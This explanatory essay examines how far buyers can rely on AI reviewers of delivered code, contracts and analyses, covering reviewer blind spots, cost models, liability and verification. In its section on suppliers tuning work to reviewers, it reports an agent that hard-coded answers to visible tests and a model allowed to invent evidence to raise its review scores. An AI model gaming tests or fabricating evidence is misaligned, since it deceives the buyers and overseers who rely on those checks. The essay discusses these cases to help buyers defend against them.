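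In 111 of the 290 approvals of wrong changes, the AI reviewer's written feedback described the defect that made the change wrong, according to language models that sorted the feedback. A buyer who reads only the verdict would miss that warning. The verdict also doesn't show how much reasoning the reviewer used. At the lowest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 approved 18 changes without using its reasoning step, and six of them were wrong.

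### Reading silence as proof

An AI review that reports no defects is weak evidence that the work is sound if the reviewer rarely finds the kind of defect that matters. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) gives an extreme example from files that tell AI coding agents how to work on a project. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns about 446 changes to such files. Three AI reviewers saw the same changes and the full repository, but each raised only 1% to 4% of those concerns. For 347 of the changes, none of the three raised any concern that the human reviewers had raised.

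The human concerns were often about whether a rule was missing, outdated or needed at all, which nobody can settle by checking the file for consistency. The AI reviewers may have raised other valid points, but a lack of complaints about a missing rule doesn't give a buyer evidence that the rules are complete. A confident tone is no better evidence, since Fukui's divided reviewers wrote confident reports on documents whose contradictions they had missed.

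Buyers can also read too much into passing tests. In METR's March 2026 study, most of the 296 AI-written changes had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed the changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one, and they could accept it or ask for changes.

METR concluded that maintainers would not merge about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. This figure is already adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes used as a control, so METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. On average, the correction narrowed the gap between the share of changes that passed the tests and the share that maintainers would merge from about 35 percentage points to 24.

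The correction rests on only 47 human-written changes, which adds uncertainty that METR's error bars leave out. The 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, so a raw rate of 34% could correspond to a corrected rate anywhere from 43% to 63%.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests: the change did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poorly written or ignored the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more failures of basic function than its predecessor, while Claude Opus 4 had more changes whose only fault was poor code quality. The results were similar when METR counted any change that a maintainer judged at least 80% finished, so final polish alone does not explain the gap.

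The agents had no chance to revise their work after receiving comments, as a human developer normally would, so the study doesn't show that they could not have satisfied the maintainers. It also doesn't show that half of such changes contain bugs. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

These studies show that a clean result can be misleading, but they did not test how buyers interpret one. No experiment appears to have measured how often buyers mistake a clean result for proof that the work has no defects.

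### When people check less

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct experiment on how AI comments affect human reviewers. Twenty-nine professional developers did 72 reviews of short programs with planted problems, from duplicated code to logic bugs. In a third of the reviews they worked alone, and in another third they started with a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4). In the rest, they started with a review that the researchers had written to list every planted problem and passed off as AI work.

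| | Alone | With ChatGPT's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who used ChatGPT's reviews added very little to them. The reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, while people working alone found half. If the developers had also found half of the problems ChatGPT missed, they would have reported about 71% of the total, assuming those problems were no harder for people to find. They kept 89% of ChatGPT's points, and most of the extra problems they reported were minor.

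The developers tended to focus on the code ChatGPT had flagged. Each of their reviews covered about as much code as a review done without ChatGPT, but the reviews overlapped more. Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started with ChatGPT's review. A buyer who gives three reviewers the same AI report before they begin may therefore get three reviews with the same gaps.

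The experiment did not find that people given an AI review spent less time or felt more certain. They took longer on average, probably because they had to check the AI's comments, but the differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. With only 24 reviews in each group, the study could have missed moderate effects. Tufano and colleagues suggest having people finish their own review before they see the AI's. They also mention an earlier experiment with 85 participants, in which existing comments helped reviewers find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

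A larger randomized trial also found no sign that people spent less time on review. In July 2023, about half of a company's developers got AutoCommenter, a tool that comments on coding practices. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports no significant change in their active reviewing time or in the number of review rounds. But the trial did not count missed bugs, and comments on coding practices may give less reassurance than an approval.

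A newer experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-written. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, and their eye movements suggested that they read them as thoroughly as the rest. So people may be more careful when they think an AI wrote the work. The experiment did not test how people review work they think an AI has already checked, and it did not measure how many bugs participants found.

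Surveys show how common the conditions for weaker checking are, but not whether AI review causes weaker checking. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% of 377 surveyed engineers and engineering leaders said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those same agents wrote. LeadDev, a publisher for software teams, conducted the November 2026 survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it.

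In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. CodeRabbit's chief executive blamed skimming on the volume of code, and that volume would be a problem with or without AI review.

Among survey respondents, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. That removes false alarms but doesn't catch defects the tool missed. Only 22% said their organizations track defects that reach production, so most could not tell if missed defects were becoming more common.

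Some developers worry that automated review makes human review shallower, so that reviewers gradually lose the skill to do it well. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) drew this theory from opinions in online discussions but did not test it.

### When suppliers tune work to the reviewer

A supplier that knows which AI reviewer the buyer uses can run it before delivery and fix whatever it finds. This is honest and improves the work, but the buyer's own review will then find little.

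In the earlier example, the supplier would find and fix 210 of the 300 defective deliveries, leaving 90 defective in 1,000, or 9%. The buyer then runs the same reviewer, which tends to miss the same defects again. If it flags only 10% of the 90, the same rate as for sound deliveries, the buyer approves 81 defective and 819 sound ones. The defective share of approved deliveries is still 9%, so the second approval gives the buyer no added assurance. A different reviewer that caught 70% of the 90 would lower the share to about 3%.

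Since October 2025, GitHub's coding agent has run a code review on its own work and tried to fix the problems it found before finishing (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*, 2025). In August 2026, GitHub also allowed Copilot's reviewer to check the agent's pull requests automatically (GitHub, 2026). A buyer who sees both reviews in the record should not count them as two independent checks.

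Tuning work to an AI reviewer becomes harmful when it improves the verdict without improving the work. The best evidence comes from tests on research papers. In *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), an AI model reviewed 984 papers and then edited them in response, for up to ten rounds. In one setting, the editor could make only cosmetic changes. In another, it could do anything that might help, including inventing evidence.

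| Version of the paper | Score rose | Score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, reviewed again | 27% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 22% |
| Any edits, including invented evidence | 36% | 28% |

Scores often change by chance, so the first row serves as a baseline. Compared with that baseline, cosmetic edits raised the scores of about nine more papers in every hundred. The effect was larger for papers that a human-run process had rejected, with scores rising for 42% of them and falling for 19%. Allowing the model to invent evidence did not raise scores more than cosmetic edits did, perhaps because the model rarely invented any or because the additions made the papers inconsistent.

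The same model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as both editor and reviewer, so the result may not apply when a supplier has to guess which model the buyer uses. No human reviewed the edited papers, and some may really have become clearer. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested several combinations of models on 60 papers and found more increases than decreases for every reviewer. However, Hatzel and colleagues found no significant effect when they used instructions based on those in that paper, and note that the original instructions may have encouraged more than cosmetic changes.

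For code, the closest evidence involves tests rather than AI reviewers. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, along with tests they could run as often as they liked. Hidden tests then checked whether the same features worked together. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones, and the gap tended to be wider on larger programs. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the answers to the visible tests.

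Deliberate tricks like this explain only part of the gap. Many agents built features that worked separately but not together, which could be ordinary bad engineering. *OWE-Bench* (2026) points out that visible and hidden results can also differ because the hidden cases are harder. Whatever the cause, visible checks make the code look better than it is. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), 5.6% to 18.8% of the AI-written code that passed every visible check failed hidden ones.

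There is little evidence that suppliers manipulate their customers' AI reviewers. Belden, writing for the consultancy UpperEdge, warns that companies will start writing proposals to appeal to clients' AI evaluators, but says there is no evidence of large suppliers hiding instructions in them. Buyers can still protect themselves with little effort by keeping some tests private, using a second reviewer that the supplier doesn't know about, and preventing delivered files from changing the reviewer's instructions.

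### Who bears the loss

If billing software starts charging customers twice, six months after an AI reviewer approved it, the contract largely determines who pays. Acceptance terms set how long the buyer has to reject the work, and under some, silence counts as acceptance. Warranty terms set the period in which the supplier must fix defects found later, and a liability cap limits what else the buyer can recover. In the Deloitte case, the client got back about 22% of the price.

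In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code supplies default rules for sales of goods, and courts have often applied them to software. A buyer who accepts goods can no longer reject them, but may be able to revoke the acceptance if a serious defect was hard to discover. The buyer must also notify the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered, or should have discovered, the defect. If the buyer's AI review described a defect, the supplier could argue that the buyer should have discovered it, even if the review ended in approval. Buyers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to read the findings.

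Few contracts deal with these questions directly. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) found that AI-specific terms were rare across more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023. The law firm Linklaters warns that requiring a client's consent for every use of AI is often unworkable, because AI is now built into ordinary software. A buyer may get more from terms about results, such as a clause saying that an automated approval is not acceptance, or a warranty that lasts long enough for rare failures like the double charge to appear.

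Responsibility is also unclear inside organizations. Respondents to the LeadDev survey disagreed about who is accountable when one AI agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. According to Kerner, 48% named the person who requested the change, and 14% named the person who approved it. GitHub tells users to review its coding agent's work thoroughly before merging it.

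Lawyers can't pass their responsibility on to an AI reviewer. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that a lawyer who relies on generative AI without an appropriate degree of independent verification could breach the duty of competence. How much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts need not read them all if an earlier test on a smaller set showed that the summaries were accurate. A test like the seeding procedure described earlier could provide similar evidence for contract review.

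Auditors have similar duties. Under the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees audits of US public companies, the partner in charge is responsible for the audit and for supervising the work, whatever software the team uses. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council reported in 2025 that the largest audit firms did not formally measure how their automated tools affected audit quality. A buyer who replaces a lawyer or an accountant with an AI reviewer loses both a human check on the work and a professional who owes these duties.

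### The case for an imperfect check

The alternative to an AI review is often a hurried look by one person. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) used AI agents to audit about 500 recent pull requests from one software team. Of these, 92% had only one human reviewer. The typical reviewer raised about 20% of the problems the agents identified, and 71% were not mentioned by any person or review bot.

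*The End of Code Review* (2026) claims that coding agents already serve every purpose of code review at least as well as people do. According to the paper, people approve AI-written code because it looks right and passes its tests, so human review becomes a formality.

Current AI reviewers find many bugs that people miss. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5's five most severe findings included 64.2% of the bugs that developers had discovered only after merging the code. Across all the open-source bugs in the tests, the best model's rate rose from 47.7% in February 2026 to 71.9% in July. Agents did up to 25.5% worse on private company code, and the tests did not measure false alarms.

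In the opening example, if a quick human check flags 25% of defective deliveries and 2% of sound ones, about 25% of the deliveries it approves are defective. With the AI reviewer, 12.5% are. Replacing the quick check with the AI would halve the risk that an approved delivery is defective, even if people stopped checking.

An AI reviewer may find more defects than a person but miss more of the ones that matter most. Suppose the AI catches 80% of 80 ordinary bugs but only 5% of 20 missing features, while a person catches 40% of each. The AI finds 65 of the 100 defects and the person finds 40, but the AI overlooks 19 of the missing features and the person overlooks 12. Using both would find about 79 defects if their misses were independent and the person still looked for problems the AI had not mentioned.

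*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI review at the AI conference AAAI-26. Of the committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI found concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught.

Some of the problems that people miss may also do little harm. Cate traced 345 problems that nobody had raised. Later fixes touched the same lines in 20 cases, compared with about 17 expected for other new code in the same pull requests. Catching more of these problems might not have prevented many bugs for that team, though the follow-up lasted six weeks at most and would have missed slower damage.

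## Whether checking work is cheaper than producing it

Solving a Sudoku may take an hour, while checking a completed grid takes about a minute. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is so hard that much of the internet's encryption depends on that difficulty. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives differential equations as another example, since a solution may be hard to find but anyone can test it by substituting it into the equation. According to the same post, an unreliable AI is acceptable when checking its answers is far easier than producing them.

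In a July 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that many tasks are easier to check than to do. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The Chinese blogger NOTA6 (2026) recounts his examples in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*. Building a product on the scale of Instagram takes a team years, but anyone can tell whether it works after a few clicks. Preparation can also make checking easier. Once a program has a thorough set of tests, checking it mostly means running them.

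A few clicks through billing software show only that it works in the cases the buyer tried. They would not reveal a bug that charges customers twice when the payment server responds late.

Some work takes longer to check than to produce. Wei's own examples include an essay, which can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a scientific hypothesis, which may take years to test. In the warehouse analysis, it takes minutes to confirm that the cited source gives a market size of $4 billion, but to find out whether the source is right, someone would have to count the warehouses again. A lawyer who wants to know whether a liability cap will hold up in court has to do the research needed to draft it properly.

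A single finding may be quick to check. If an AI reviewer reports that clause 9 caps the supplier's liability and clause 31 removes the cap, a lawyer can read both clauses in a few minutes. Approving the contract is harder because it means accepting every clause and every way the clauses might interact. The difference in effort between checking work and producing it therefore helps AI review much more when it finds a defect than when it finds none.

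### A proof that a computer can check

Proofs written for a computer are the extreme case of work that takes people little effort to check. In Lean, a language for such proofs, a computer checks every step. If an AI system produced a Lean proof with 10 million lines, nobody would have to read it, which would take a person almost four months without sleep at one line per second.

People still have to confirm that the proof establishes the right statement. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, says that the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If a Lean statement covers only the zeros up to a certain height, the computer can accept every step of a proof that doesn't settle the hypothesis. People also have to check that the definitions mean what mathematicians mean by them and that the proof adds no assumptions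 of its own. These checks take expertise, but the amount of reading doesn't grow with the length of the proof, and the producer's reliability doesn't matter.

Code, contracts and reports each have parts that a program can check exactly, but people have much more left to judge.

| Work | What an exact check can settle | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Whether every step follows | Whether the statement is the right one |
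| Billing software | Whether it passes a set of tests or, with more effort, meets a formal specification | Whether the tests or specification cover what the business needs |
| Supply contract | Whether cross-references lead to real clauses and amounts match the agreed terms | Whether the terms protect the buyer and a court would enforce them |
| Market analysis | Whether the sums are right and quotations match their sources | Whether the sources are right and the recommendation follows |

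Software is the deliverable closest to a mathematical proof. A buyer could require that no combination of delays, retries and crashes ever leads to two charges for the same invoice, and an engineer could turn that requirement into a specification for a proof checker. Someone would still have to describe the payment company's behavior accurately. If the proof wrongly assumed that the company ignores duplicate requests, it would be valid but wouldn't rule out double charges. Most software is delivered with tests instead of a proof, and tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

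A program can compare a contract's amounts and deadlines with the agreed terms, but no program can settle what "reasonable efforts" will mean in a dispute. A market analysis may be even harder to check, because the brief often includes a question but no criteria for a correct answer.

### What a review costs in total

The price of running an AI reviewer is often the smallest part of what a review costs. The total is:

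running the reviewer + sorting true from false findings + fixing real defects + expected loss from residual defects

Suppose a large delivery contains 140 defects and a cheap reviewer finds 84 of them, for a recall of 60%. If its precision is 30%, someone has to read 84 / 0.30 = 280 findings, of which 196 are false. At five minutes each, reading them all takes more than 23 hours, including over 16 hours on false findings.

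The table compares this reviewer with a better one that costs 50 times as much to run. Staff time costs $120 an hour and sorting one finding takes five minutes, so each finding costs $10 to sort. Fixing a defect costs $100. Each missed defect has a 5% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, so its expected cost is $500, before anything the buyer can recover from the supplier.

| | No review | Cheap reviewer | Better reviewer |
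|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0% | 60% | 70% |
| Precision | not applicable | 30% | 70% |
| Findings to read | 0 | 280 | 140 |
| Running the reviewer | $0 | $20 | $1,000 |
| Sorting findings | $0 | $2,800 | $1,400 |
| Fixing defects | $0 | $8,400 | $9,800 |
| Expected loss from missed defects | $70,000 | $28,000 | $21,000 |
| Total | $70,000 | $39,220 | $33,200 |

The cheap reviewer saves $980 in running costs but makes the total $6,020 higher. In general, a cheaper reviewer raises the total when:

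running cost saved < extra sorting cost + extra missed defects × (expected loss − cost of fixing)

Here the right-hand side is $1,400 + 14 × $400, or $7,000. The cheap reviewer would be the better buy if both reviewers had 60% recall and sorting a finding took only one minute, because its findings would cost $320 more to sort but it would cost $980 less to run.

Review can also cost more than it saves. If each missed defect cost only $100, the buyer would pay $14,000 with no review, $16,400 with the better reviewer and $16,820 with the cheap one. Missed typos in an internal memo may well cost this little.

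Five minutes per finding is an assumption, and people tired of false findings make mistakes. If the buyer's staff wrongly dismissed a fifth of the cheap reviewer's real findings, about 17 more defects would remain and the total would rise by about $6,700.

Running costs can grow too, especially if the buyer pays for repeated scans. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) studied 465 pull requests written by AI agents and found that a code-quality score predicted how much text the AI models processed, mainly in the reading stage. The size of the fixing stage followed the number of comments instead. Each extra pass over difficult code could therefore add to the bill, even if it finds nothing.

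Checking work can take longer than producing it and still save time overall. Suppose a person writes a billing module in 40 hours and a colleague checks it in 5. An AI system then writes a similar module with one hour of supervision, but checking takes 8 hours because nobody on the team knows the code. Checking now takes eight times as long as producing, yet the total has fallen from 45 hours to 9. However, the colleague can check fewer modules. With 20 hours a week for review, they could check four of the old modules but only two and a half of the new ones.

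### More code and longer reviews

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) looked for this kind of bottleneck in records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The August version of their paper covers 718 firms, 700,000 workers and about 300 million events, such as code changes and completed tasks, from January 2021 to March 2026.

Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms having adopted AI at different times. It compares the change at a firm after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted AI or never did. If coding output rose 35% at adopters and 5% at the other firms, the estimated effect would be about 30 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed similar trends without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that the trends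 would have been similar, because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption by different amounts, for reasons that probably have little to do with a firm's growth.

After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose 30%, commits (saved changes) 20% and pull requests 23%, but finished work did not measurably rise. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting tasks and whole projects marked as resolved in Jira, a tool for tracking work, and could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change, so larger tasks probably don't explain why the count didn't measurably rise.

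Reviews became slower and more demanding. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the August version, average review time rose 49% and comments per pull request rose 35%. The share of pull requests for which reviewers requested changes rose from 13% to about 25%.

A November update, described in Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, covers 655 firms up to August 2026 and changes the result for finished work. Lines of code rose 44% and resolved tasks rose 13.7%, though the second increase was only borderline statistically significant. The August version had narrowly ruled out an increase in resolved tasks that large, so "no measurable rise" may already be out of date. The time from submitting a pull request to approval rose 56.1%, so the review delay remained.

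Several things could explain longer reviews. Agents may produce worse drafts, which would fit with the additional requests for changes, especially since the average pull request did not get significantly larger. Reviewers may also have become stricter. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company had begun requiring senior approval for AI-written code after such code caused outages. Or some firms may have adopted agents just as they started difficult projects, which might have slowed reviews anyway.

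Review may not be the only thing holding back finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar drop-off among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The three generations of AI coding tools together raised commits by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by about 30%. The paper discusses both human review and product launches as possible bottlenecks.

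The extra review time may have been useful. According to Woodruff, bug reports per developer did not change significantly in the November version. He takes this as a sign that reviewers were catching the agents' mistakes, though he notes that bug reports are a poor measure of outages. Jellyfish's customers may also be more disciplined than most firms.

The study can't show what would happen if AI did most of the reviewing. Nearly 80% of the firms had used an AI review tool by March 2026, but these tools had commented on only 10.8% of pull requests.

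### Reviewers who like AI review and still fall behind

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most with heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of the company's active reviewers in July and August 2026. They used 2,590 responses, from about 9% of the people they had invited. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft.

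Among respondents, 78% said AI review had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. Reviews were also faster for 68% and slower for 11%. But 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI began writing code, while 22% said it had become easier.

Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much people used or encountered AI review, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up with reviews. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, with a correlation of 0.16. This doesn't show that the tools failed, because developers with the longest queues may be the most likely to try them. One interviewee said he had built his review agent because he could have spent eight hours a day on reviews.

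Some evidence points the other way. Atlassian, which makes Jira, reported from an observational study that the median time to complete a pull request fell 30.8% with its own AI reviewer, according to Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026). Both results could be true, since a tool can speed up each review while the number of reviews grows even faster.

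The survey also suggests why sorting findings takes a lot of work. Of the respondents, 28% found AI feedback difficult or slow to verify at least half the time, and 54% found that it missed important issues at least that often. The first problem raises the sorting cost in the model above, and the second raises the loss from residual defects.

Some of the work has moved from the people who submit code to the people who review it. Among respondents, 49% said that authors were now less able to explain their changes, while 26% said the opposite. One interviewee complained of "zero responsibility on the authors." *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers and found that 60.7% considered low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, including 25.9% who considered them a major one.

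When Newman and colleagues asked what helped, apart from AI tools, respondents most often chose having authors review their own work before submitting it, closely followed by getting more information about what the author intended. Nobody has shown that either practice shortens the queue, but both would shift more of the checking to the person who saves time by using AI.

### Human checking as a limit on automation

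In the LeadDev survey described earlier, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, according to Kerner. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect a similar problem across the economy. In their theory, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result depends on limited human time and experience. As the cost of automation falls faster than the cost of verification, AI can do more and more work that people can't afford to check.

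Catalini and colleagues call work that is cheap to automate and affordable to verify the "safe industrial zone". Work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify falls in the "runaway risk zone", where a firm may still gain by using unchecked output while other people bear much of the risk. The researchers point out that the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people could check in seconds. They also expect expertise to become scarcer, because AI is taking over the junior work through which people learn to check.

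Skeptics of having AI verify AI say it creates false confidence because the models share blind spots. Evidence in earlier sections supports part of that claim, but AI reviewers also catch many defects that producers and human reviewers miss, which leaves fewer for people to find.

The theory also depends on human checking remaining expensive. Lean is a serious counterexample, since it lets people accept a proof far too long for any of them to read. Catalini and colleagues allow for investment in better ways to verify work, so the disagreement is partly about how much work can benefit from it. The potential seems large for calculations and well-specified software, but it is harder to see what the equivalent of Lean would be for judging whether a contract suits a particular buyer.

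A third objection is that buyers don't need to verify everything. They can test a sample, limit the harm a mistake could do, or have the supplier bear the loss. Catalini and colleagues include insurance and liability in their own proposals. However, a sample may miss a rare defect, and compensation may not cover the damage.

Chen and Stratton simulated how much review could limit software output over five years. Woodruff reports that in their simulation, output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace and 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. The simulation assumes that review is the bottleneck, so its results can't confirm that assumption.

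### What makes work cheap to check

NOTA6 lists the five features that, according to Wei, make a task easy to verify. The answer is objectively right or wrong, checking takes seconds, and someone can check many answers at once. The result of the check also closely matches the quality of the work, and the check can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. Ranking matters a great deal in training AI, which Wei was writing about, but a buyer deciding whether to accept one delivery can usually do without it.

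The fourth feature is easy to overlook. A test suite is objective and fast and can check thousands of versions of a program, but if it never delays the payment server, a program that passes can still charge customers twice. Adding a test with that delay would help the buyer more than running the existing tests more often.

Work also takes less effort to check when the producer supplies the evidence. For the billing software, that could mean small changes, each with a stated purpose and a test that fails without the change. For the supply contract, it could mean a list that matches every agreed term to a clause and explains any departure from the buyer's playbook. The consultants could deliver their spreadsheet with live formulas and a page reference for every outside figure. The buyer still has to check this evidence, since an AI producer can invent a page reference as easily as a fact, but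 looking up a cited page takes less time than searching for the source.

Reviewers already familiar with the code can check a change faster than newcomers. According to Woodruff, they did 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's November data. A firm can't quickly hire more of them, and there may be fewer in a few years if AI writes most of the code and nobody studies it.

Some questions remain hard to check however well the producer prepares. The consultants can make the arithmetic of their forecast easy to check, but the buyer can only argue about whether the market will grow by 6% a year, and won't find out for a decade.
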